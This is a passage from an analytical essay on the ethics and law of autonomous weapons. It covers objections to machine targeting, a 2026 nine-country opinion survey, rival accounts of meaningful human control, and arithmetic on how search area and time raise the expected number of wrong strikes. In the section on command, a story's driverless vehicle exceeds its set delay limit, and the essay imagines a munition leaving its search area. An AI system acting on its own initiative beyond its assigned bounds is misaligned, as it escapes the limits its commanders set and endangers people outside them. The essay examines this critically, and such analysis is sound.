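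Machines also lack bad motives. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2015 paper, admit that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers a further argument, that machines may be preferable even to troops with ideal motives because deploying machines preserves human life.

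Unthinking weapons pose a different problem for the first premise. A proximity fuse bursts an artillery shell when it senses something nearby. The fuse has no reasons, but nobody objects, because the gunner has them. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon also has reasons, such as stopping rocket fire on a town. The argument works only if the autonomous weapon, unlike the fuse, decides something that the officer has not decided.

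The gunner and the officer differ only in degree. The gunner usually knows roughly what the shell will hit, whereas the officer may have approved only a type of target in a certain area. MacIntosh (2017) compares sending a robot to sending a soldier whom one does not directly control, a relationship that moral and legal rules already cover. This comparison helps explain the officer's role but does not answer the objection, because the soldier can have reasons of their own.

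An ordinary landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, while an improved one might recognise a child and not explode. Purves and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their view, which is that the improved mine faces a serious objection that the ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They add that sparing civilians also counts, and could make the improved mine better overall.

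They present their whole argument as giving a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, takes them to conclude that deploying such weapons is impermissible, and rejects the argument as unsound. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how many extra mistakes acting for the right reasons could justify. In an example of Danaher's, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 percent of the time. Over 100 attacks, insisting on the soldier would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong target. It is hard to believe that the soldier's better reasons could justify that to the people attacked.

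### Dignity and respect

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought a related objection to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they followed the law and saved lives overall. He argued that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not have power over life and death. He called on governments to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

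Robert Sparrow, whose work on surrender appeared earlier, examined the idea behind this objection in 2016. He drew on *War and Massacre*, a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attack in war is permissible only if the attacker relates to the target as a person and attacks because of something that makes that person a legitimate target.
2. Only another person can relate to the target in this way.
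3. When a machine selects the target, no person does.
4. Therefore the attack is disrespectful, however accurate it is.

Shooting a machine-gunner to stop him firing can meet Nagel's condition. Bombing the gunner's family to make him give up cannot.

Sparrow himself doubts the third step. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever triggers it. If the missile officer can still respect the people she kills, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon presumably can too. If she cannot, the objection also applies to much of modern warfare, such as bombing a barracks, where nobody considers each man asleep inside.

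Skerker and colleagues also read Nagel differently, as mainly concerned with why someone is attacked. Attacking a man for something he chose, such as becoming a combatant, respects him in a way that attacking him for his ethnicity or location does not. A machine that can tell combatants from civilians could meet that standard. A strike could also fail it even though a human approved it. For example, an army might approve a strike on a man whom software flagged partly because he often changed address. The army would say that it attacked him as a suspected fighter and that his moves were only evidence, but that defence is weak if nobody checked the evidence.

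Sparrow's second version relies on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although it causes the dead no pain, because people understand it as contempt. What counts as contempt varies between societies and can change, but the duty to respect the dead does not depend on any one custom. Sparrow argues that most people likewise see sending a robot to kill as deeply disrespectful, and that this is enough to justify a treaty against it. He acknowledges that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

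Skerker and colleagues reply that methods such as poison gas and napalm are evil in themselves because they cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not cause. But that does not answer the example of the corpse, which cannot suffer. Their doubts about relying on opinion surveys are a stronger challenge to this version of the objection, because it depends on people sharing the revulsion.

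Avoidable deaths offend dignity too. If soldiers attacking a town would kill 20 civilians and machines would kill 10, insisting on soldiers means ten more civilians die, and they could fairly ask how this respects them. Sparrow discusses a somewhat similar real case. Brian Williams claimed that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the civilians can choose only between two threats. He is right that their preference does not justify attacking them. But if an attack will happen anyway, it seems odd to protect their dignity by choosing the method they fear more.

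The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* bases its objection on mercy. People can feel compassion and decline to kill even when killing would be permissible, as the Rangers did with the girl who reported their position. Replacing them with machines removes that possibility. This is a real loss when the machine replaces a soldier who would have been close enough to see the target's face, but a much smaller one when it replaces a long-range missile.

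### A permission given only to people

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think these objections point to something real but misidentify it. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they follow the rules, whichever side's cause is just. Their explanation is that each soldier, by taking on the role, gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return. They conclude that this arrangement excludes machines:

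1. A soldier may attack an enemy without wronging him only because the enemy has given up his right against such attacks.
2. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties, who understands the value of human life and can hold back for moral reasons.
3. Machines are not capable of this.
4. An officer cannot pass the permission on to something that could not have received it.
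5. Therefore an autonomous weapon wrongs even the enemy soldiers it attacks.

Skerker and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with an accountant. A client who lets an accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to the accountant sending them to another firm. A rifle raises no such problem, because the soldier chooses the target.

The argument explains why a soldier might object to an autonomous weapon but not to a rifle that kills him just as surely. It relies on a disputed doctrine, since some philosophers deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have any permission to kill. The authors do not try to persuade these philosophers, and say they mainly want to explain why many people find the weapons grotesque. One of the three authors says in a footnote that he does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist.

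The argument also has an internal difficulty. Soldiers never sign this agreement, and its terms are inferred partly from what benefits soldiers on both sides, such as a rule against needless violence. If a machine recognised surrender more reliably than people do, they would benefit from allowing it too. Defenders of the argument would answer that one cannot give up a right to a machine any more than to a toaster. But soldiers could agree instead that enemy officers may use such machines, just as the client could have let her accountant use another firm.

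### Responsibility for a wrongful death

Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in "Killer Robots", a 2007 article. He imagined machines advanced enough to make choices much as people do, but not advanced enough to be moral agents. Skerker and colleagues set out his argument in six steps, which reduce to these:

1. It is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths of enemy combatants that we cause.
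2. We cannot justly hold the programmer or the commander responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon.
3. We cannot justly hold the weapon responsible.
4. There is nobody else.
5. Therefore it is wrong to wage war with such weapons.

The second step depends on the weapon's choices being too independent for anyone to have foreseen them. The third step is plausible for current machines, which nobody can meaningfully punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that can interpret blame and respond to it. That might improve the robots, but a bereaved family would be unlikely to accept that adjusting a program makes anyone answer for the death.

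Most replies dispute the second step. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that these weapons extend human will, and that international humanitarian law requires commanders to know enough about a weapon to be responsible for using it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, holds that the existing morality of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* is more cautious. A machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires, so the operator is the better candidate for blame. But it may be unfair to blame the operator for something the machine did unpredictably.

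How far the replies succeed depends on what went wrong. Suppose an autonomous drone kills a farmer whose truck it mistook for a rocket launcher. If the commander sent it over a crowded market against the manual's advice, the commander is to blame. If the manufacturer hid failed tests, its managers are to blame. If a minister rushed the drone into service without proper tests, the minister is to blame. In each case somebody took a risk they should not have taken, though nobody chose to kill the farmer.

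In the difficult case, everyone took proper care and the drone failed in a way nobody could have expected, so there may be no one to blame. That also happens without autonomous weapons. American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, although a person had approved the shot. If it were always wrong to use a weapon that might kill someone without anyone being at fault, armies could use hardly any weapons.

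A government can also answer for a death that is nobody's fault. It can investigate, admit what happened, compensate the family and withdraw the weapon. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone is convicted. This meets much of the practical need for accountability, although the family still has no individual to blame.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, rather than responsibility. Officials would set a tolerable failure rate, as they do for bridges and medicines. About ten of every 10,000 attacks would be wrongful if they accepted a rate of one in 1,000. The officials would be answerable for choosing that rate, even if no one was to blame for any particular attack. The comparison is limited because people who cross a bridge benefit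 from it, while a farmer wrongly attacked by a drone gains nothing from the drone.

The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow claimed, but it could still cause harm. A commander who expects the software to be blamed has less reason to be careful. In the experiments described earlier, people judged pilots and machines differently for the same decision, so the public may not blame those who took the risk. One account of meaningful human control is meant to prevent this by requiring that investigators be able to trace each outcome to someone who understood the weapon.

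### The Martens clause and public opinion

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it for the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Under its modern form, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons and that public conscience condemns them, so using them is unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. Researchers can partly test whether the public condemns these weapons.

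For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos set quotas for age, gender and region to match each country's internet users. It collected the answers between 28 January and 2 March 2026, so nearly all probably came before the strike on the school in Minab.

Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not directly involve killing: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. Participants also said how far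 they agreed with statements including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

The table shows average answers. The midpoint of each scale is 4.

| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
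| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Yet people in all nine countries agreed, mostly very strongly, that machines should never make such decisions without human control. Many participants must have endorsed this principle and found the system at least fairly acceptable.

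The wording of the question probably explains some of this. It describes a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", so people can rate it without imagining civilian deaths. The averages may also overstate support, because people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six uses. In France, 326 of the 1,000 participants gave the autonomous system no rating, compared with 97 in China.

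Participants' general opinion of AI predicted their answers better than their moral objections did. Among otherwise similar people, those who scored one standard deviation higher on seeing AI as a benefit to society rated the autonomous system 0.74 points higher. Those whose moral objections to autonomous weapons were one standard deviation stronger rated it only 0.17 points lower. Jungherr and colleagues think the link with moral objections would probably be stronger for an offensive weapon. Across all six uses, moral objections predicted almost no difference in ratings.

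These results do not fit the claim that public conscience simply condemns autonomous weapons. They also weaken Sparrow's argument from convention, which relied on an earlier poll that found strong hostility to them. A campaigner could accurately quote the last column of the table and a manufacturer the middle one, even though both columns describe the same people.

Even a clear survey result would not settle what is right. Large majorities have approved of terrible things, and a person who spends a few seconds on a question has not necessarily consulted their conscience. Public opinion matters to whether an act is disrespectful if disrespect depends partly on what people take the act to mean, but it does not determine whether a machine can act for reasons. The drafters of the Martens clause presumably had in mind something more settled than an average rating, such as a conviction that people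 still hold after hearing the arguments.

### Which objections better machines would answer

A "better" machine could be one that is more accurate or one that has a mind. Greater accuracy would answer the objections about mistakes but few of the others. The table sorts the objections by what would answer them and by whether they also apply to decision-support systems.

| Objection | What would remove it | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
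|---|---|---|
| Rules cannot capture moral judgement | Software that judges well without written rules | Yes, if people adopt its judgements unexamined |
| A machine cannot kill for the right reasons | A machine that can act for reasons | Only if the approver has no reason beyond the machine's advice |
| No person relates to the target | A machine that is a moral agent | Yes, if nobody considers the individual |
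| Killing by machine expresses contempt | A change in what people take it to mean | Weakly, since people accept such software more readily |
| Machines cannot show mercy | A machine capable of compassion | Yes, if the approver never sees enough to be moved |
| Soldiers give the permission only to people | A machine capable of having duties | No, as long as a person really chooses the target |
| Nobody is responsible | Mostly predictable machines and clear duties | Yes, since blame can fall between approver, analyst and developer |

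Several entries in the last column depend on how the approver works. An officer who spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, as Yuval Abraham's sources described, had hardly any reason of his own for the strike, knew almost nothing about the person and had little chance to feel mercy. A rule that banned autonomous weapons but allowed that kind of approval would leave most of these objections unanswered. Having an officer examine the evidence and choose the target would answer nearly all of them, even if software had first suggested the name.

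The objections that would still apply if machines were more accurate are also the hardest to weigh. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that theirs can be outweighed, and Skerker and his co-authors take no position on whether such objections override the number of lives saved. If a machine halved civilian deaths, the objection that it does not act for reasons would seem a poor ground for refusing it. But if it made about as many mistakes as soldiers do, even a modest objection of principle would be enough reason to prefer the soldiers.

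## What makes human control of a weapon meaningful

Several of the moral objections to autonomous weapons are much weaker if a person really chooses the target. Since 2013, people debating what that requires have often used the phrase "meaningful human control". Most of them agree about the extreme cases but disagree about a weapon that a well-informed officer sends out, within limits, to find its own targets.

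### What the phrase was meant to exclude

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, while criticising its own government. A defence minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from the defence ministry had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system assessed the principles of IHL properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that somebody always sets a few parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough control.

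Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. It said that operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why a particular object has been proposed as a target. It also said that a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

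Article 36's memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013), described the case that the phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude. A person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. This person is in the loop because no strike can happen without them, but a simple switch could do the same job. The reported 20-second checks of names from Lavender come close to this.

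Article 36 (2016) later explained the idea with two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and pressing a button without understanding does not count as control. People must therefore have a substantial degree of control, and "meaningful" refers to a threshold that governments have yet to define.

Article 36 also had a legal reason for referring to individual attacks. IHL requires people to judge each attack, though one attack may include several targets. The group feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "attack". For example, an army that now judges a strike on one column of trucks might come to treat a week of searching across a province as a single attack, and judge it only once. Its lawyers would still review the attack, but they would know much less about the civilians at risk. *Considering how Meaningful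 Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published in 2014 by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were already using the phrase without "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or some of the weapon's functions.

### Informed operators and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, based their account on how armed forces already use weapons. They propose three conditions:

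1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its users, so that they can control it effectively.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. It wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even an attack with a thrown rock can't be called off after the throw.

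One example is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. All his information comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile. He still has meaningful control because he uses what he knows about the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. People can also rely on each other's decisions. A pilot who bombs a planned target may have had no part in choosing it, in which case the people who chose it are responsible for that choice.

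Horowitz and Scharre argue that governments are unlikely to adopt a definition that rules out weapons already in uncontroversial use. They are probably right, but it is hard to find faults in current practice using a standard built to fit it. At least 30 countries had automated defences against missiles and aircraft, and Horowitz and Scharre count these among their examples of meaningful control. Yet they also cite the 2003 shootdowns by Patriot, one of these defences, as a real case of the accountability gap that such control is supposed to prevent. Either the Patriot crews lacked meaningful control, or having it was not enough to prevent the gap.

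### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew instead on the philosophy of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street, know they ought to help, and still be unable to go outside. Their decision does not respond to a reason they recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

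Their first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must also be able to do this in situations that have not occurred. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and act accordingly, and if there were none, it would not report any. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different.

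One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The radar networks described earlier relied on a similar shortcut. To find out whether a system relies on the relevant fact, testers have to change that fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

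The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The person need not be in control at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

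Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is not under meaningful human control because nobody both understands its limits and accepts responsibility.

An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and that control is why the commander is guilty. People can gain control of a machine by changing its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane. Similarly, a commander could send a weapon that cannot recognise civilians only to places where there are none.

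The tracing condition seems too weak in one respect, because the one person who understands the weapon could be an engineer far from the war. Suppose the engineer knew that the weapon mistook trucks carrying pipes for rocket launchers, and accepted the blame. That would satisfy the condition even if the officer who launched the weapon did not know about the flaw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want commanders to understand their weapons well, but their definition does not require it.

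### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof doubts that control belongs to any one person. Her research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people involved in targeting. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, she describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended choice of weapons. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to within range, where a computer displays a suggested release time. The pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law.

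This pilot's role looks uncomfortably like pressing a button when a light comes on. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) thinks one could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, but that this may be the wrong question, because many people make the important decisions, at different times and often before anyone has chosen a weapon. She would ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over these decisions, and she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* similarly argues that, after an imagined strike that kills six non-combatants, investigators should look beyond the operator to the designers and the planner who sent the weapon there.

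Ekelhof's description is realistic, and it gives a reason to avoid rules that cover only the last person to handle the weapon. But when many people share control, each may assume that somebody else has made the difficult judgement. The pilot's trust is reasonable only because somebody did examine that compound.

### The three accounts applied to one weapon

Suppose analysts report a truck-mounted rocket launcher somewhere in ten square kilometres of farmland. An officer sends a loitering munition to circle there for half an hour and dive on the first vehicle that matches its profile of a launcher. Nobody will see the vehicle before the strike or be able to recall the munition.

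Armies already have weapons that work this way on a smaller scale. Article 36's 2013 memo describes artillery shells such as the SMArt 155, whose sensors search a set area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and attack the first match. The group warns that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match too.

| Question | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Ekelhof |
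|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have control? | The operators, who may rely on others' decisions | At least one person who designs or uses the system | The military organisation |
| What do people have to know? | Enough to ensure that their own actions are lawful | The system's abilities and effects, and that others may hold them responsible | Whatever their part of the targeting process requires |
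| What must be true of the weapon? | Its makers have tested it and its users can control it | It responds to the relevant reasons and facts | No separate condition |

By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, the launch is probably acceptable if the officer knows that the roads are nearly empty and how often the munition mistakes civilian vehicles for launchers. The army must also have trained her, and testers must have tested the munition against farm vehicles. If she sends the munition over a whole district for an afternoon, her decision is just as conscious, but she cannot know much about what the munition will encounter.

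Tracing should be easy to satisfy if the officer has this training and accepts that she will answer for the strike. Tracking is harder. She wants to destroy the launcher because it threatens a town, but the munition responds to its shape. If a school bus stopped beside the launcher, she would have a strong reason to hold fire, but the munition would dive anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold for reliability, so the launch might still satisfy tracking if a bus is very unlikely to come. The staff could reduce that risk by choosing fields away from any road.

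Ekelhof's approach would be to list who made each judgement. A commander set the rules of engagement, analysts chose the area, engineers set the matching threshold, a lawyer reviewed the plan and the officer launched the munition. But nobody estimated the civilian harm at the point of impact, because nobody knew where that would be. In the F-16 case, planners had made that estimate for the compound. The list shows that this judgement is missing but does not determine whether the strike may go ahead without it. Ekelhof accepts that meaningful human control could still help to set the threshold for when a strike may go ahead.

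A short search of empty farmland could therefore be acceptable under all three accounts. The accounts differ most on whether the munition must be able to respond to the bus.

### What limits can achieve

Limits on the search are the main form of control left once the munition is in the air, and their effect on mistaken identity is easy to calculate. If *r* civilian vehicles come into view per square kilometre per hour, the weapon searches an area *A* for a time *T*, and it wrongly matches a share *f* of those vehicles, the expected number of wrong matches is

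*N* = *r* × *A* × *T* × *f*.

The table uses two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour. If wrong matches happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*N*).

| Area | Time | Civilian vehicles seen | False-match rate | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 km² | 5 hours | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
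| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 km² | 5 hours | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 km² | 5 hours | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |

Making the search area ten times larger increases the expected errors as much as searching for ten times as long, and doing both multiplies them by 100. Article 36 made this argument without numbers in 2016. It added that the comparison holds only between equally complex places, since a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

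The last row shows the effect of limiting the type of target. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* argues that such a limit can reduce the number of civilian vehicles that resemble the intended targets. If a narrower profile cuts the false-match rate from 1 to 0.1 percent, the long search produces one wrong match instead of ten.

Limiting the number of strikes caps the damage, but the chance of hitting the right vehicle still depends mostly on the area, the time and the profile. A loitering munition can strike only once, so it might hit one civilian vehicle but not ten. Suppose the area contains one launcher, which the munition comes across at a random moment and recognises 90 percent of the time. In the small, short search, it hits the launcher about 86 percent of the time and a civilian vehicle about 5 percent of the time, and otherwise finds no match.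 In the large, long search, it hits a civilian vehicle about 91 percent of the time, because it will probably come across a false match before it finds the launcher.

Dividing a search into smaller ones doesn't reduce errors by itself. An army could cover 100 square kilometres for five hours with 100 separate missions, each over ten square kilometres for half an hour, and it should still expect ten wrong matches. The limits help if they lead the army to search less, or if the staff look again before each launch, when they might learn that the launcher has left or that a market has opened on the road.

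### What limits cannot do

The calculation depends on the staff's estimates of traffic and the false-match rate, and either can be wrong. If refugees start using the road and traffic rises from 2 to 200 vehicles per square kilometre per hour, the small, short search produces ten expected wrong matches, as many as the large one did before. The false-match rate can also change from place to place. A munition that mistakes every truck carrying pipes for a launcher, but makes no other mistakes, has a rate of 1 percent where one vehicle in a hundred is such a truck. The rate could be far higher near a pipe factory.

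The formula also leaves out strikes that are wrong even though the target is a real launcher, for example because its crew is surrendering or it is parked against a farmhouse. A shorter search gives less time for these situations to arise after launch, but it does not enable the munition to detect them.

The commander's intentions may change as well, for instance if the two sides agree a ceasefire while the munition is in the air. An off switch would help only if the radio link works and someone hears the news in time. Article 36 warns against treating switches and self-destruct mechanisms as solutions in themselves. Its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* asks governments to add a duty on users to understand a weapon and its effects in the place where they use it. Without that understanding, an officer cannot know whether a half-hour limit is strict or generous.

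### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics complain that "meaningful" is undefined. Horowitz and Scharre thought the phrase "meaningful human control" could become a platitude that only appears to settle the problem. Article 36 answers that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague, and that it always intended the phrase to start a discussion about the necessary elements of control.

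That is a fair defence of a slogan but a weaker one of a legal rule. The phrase clearly excludes the person with the button and clearly permits a soldier who watches an enemy gunner and shoots. The officer with the loitering munition falls in between, and two governments could both endorse the phrase while disagreeing about her. They would have to agree on specifics, such as how large an area she may search, for how long, and what she must know about the traffic there.

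### Control that is too slow

Another objection is that people often cannot supervise a machine in real time. Devitt (2023) distinguishes three cases. A defence against incoming missiles acts too fast for people to follow. A vehicle that crosses the deep ocean at a few knots does so little that nobody can stay alert while watching it. A swarm may contain too many machines for anyone to oversee at once. Hepworth and colleagues add that if control depends on a constant radio link, the enemy can try to jam it.

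The objection is strong against accounts that require constant supervision, such as Hepworth and colleagues' definition of meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. But Horowitz and Scharre explicitly accept weapons that nobody can recall, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be far away in time and space. Article 36 suggests that people may need to be able to intervene when a weapon operates for a long time, but it does not ask them to steer the weapon. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law likewise says that the earliest version of the idea did not require physical control of the weapon, and describes human control as the structures people create to manage war.

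So human control can still be meaningful despite the objection, but much of it must come before the launch. If people can do less afterwards, the staff need to know more beforehand and the limits have to be tighter.

### Meaningful human command

Commanders do not control soldiers in this sense either. A captain who orders a patrol to hold a bridge does not watch every shot or expect to be able to stop one. Hepworth and colleagues therefore think "control" is the wrong word for both people and machines that act on their own. They and Devitt propose "meaningful human command" instead, though they mean different things by it.

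Devitt bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" authorising a machine to take certain actions in certain future situations. They would first work with the machine extensively in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems so that people could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow systems so that people stayed attentive. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the machine did with what the directive allowed.

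This makes good use of the time before a battle, because a crew may have ten seconds to respond to a missile, but its commanders can spend months deciding when the ship's defences may fire by themselves. The medical comparison is weaker in unexpected situations. If a directive does not fit a patient's condition, doctors and relatives can ask what the patient would have wanted, while the machine would have to interpret its directive alone. The comparison is also weaker because patients make decisions about their own bodies, while the people near a target never agreed to the commander's directive. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not explain behaviour that nobody anticipated, and that it is still unclear whether such machines can be predictable enough.

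Hepworth and colleagues propose giving machines orders through mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Most Western armies say they work this way. Hepworth and colleagues would also let a machine divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. The commander would approve a purpose and some boundaries, rather than approving particular actions in advance as Devitt proposes.

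They consider six principles of mission command and compare their conclusions with those of an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker in 2020.

| Does the principle apply to machines? | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
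| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |

The evidence for these upgrades is thin. Hepworth and colleagues rely mainly on recent progress in AI and on their invented story of the driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. They also write that researchers have not yet defined, let alone measured, machines' understanding of a shared task. That makes it hard to see how Hepworth and colleagues can be confident that a machine shares its commander's understanding.

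### Can an officer command a machine like a subordinate?

Software can already do some of what a subordinate does. In the story, the vehicle offers the commander three routes with different risks and repeats the order back before it leaves. A language model could probably do both today. But repeating an order correctly shows only that the machine received the words. A good lieutenant also asks what to do if the bridge is full of refugees. The language models in WARBENCH, described earlier, rarely asked for clarification when their information was incomplete or contradictory.

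A lieutenant is also bound by the law and must refuse a plainly unlawful order, so when a captain delegates an attack to her, a second person judges it. Article 36 argues that machines do not apply the law and only carry out a process whose results a human commander has to anticipate. An officer who delegates the attack to a munition therefore gains no second judgement, unless its designers have built in something that serves the same purpose.

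Courts can punish the lieutenant, which gives her a personal reason to be careful. Hepworth and colleagues say that people would remain accountable for the machine, but they assign much of this accountability to the military unit as a whole. A unit can investigate and improve its procedures, but the responsibility gap could reopen unless somebody in the unit also satisfies the tracing condition.

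Initiative is the hardest quality to transfer. The vehicle in the story exceeded its limit on delay when its message failed to get through. A loitering munition that showed the same initiative might follow a launcher out of its ten square kilometres and search the next ten. That would double the area searched and the expected number of wrong matches, and nobody would have checked the added ground. A commander can relax a limit for a soldier because the soldier understands its purpose, but the munition's limit may be the only protection for people outside its area.

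An army could test whether a weapon should be given more freedom by giving it and a group of lieutenants the same order, such as to destroy launchers that threaten a town, and then changing one fact at a time. The launcher might be burnt out, captured by friendly troops or parked beside a bus. If the weapon held its fire in the same cases as the best lieutenants, including cases its designers had not prepared it for, the commander would have some reason to trust it to pursue a purpose. This test applies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition for meaningful human control, so meaningful human command depends on the kind of control it is supposed to replace. Until a weapon passes such a test, its commander has to rely on limits that the weapon cannot change.

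## The dispute between governments over a rule on human judgement

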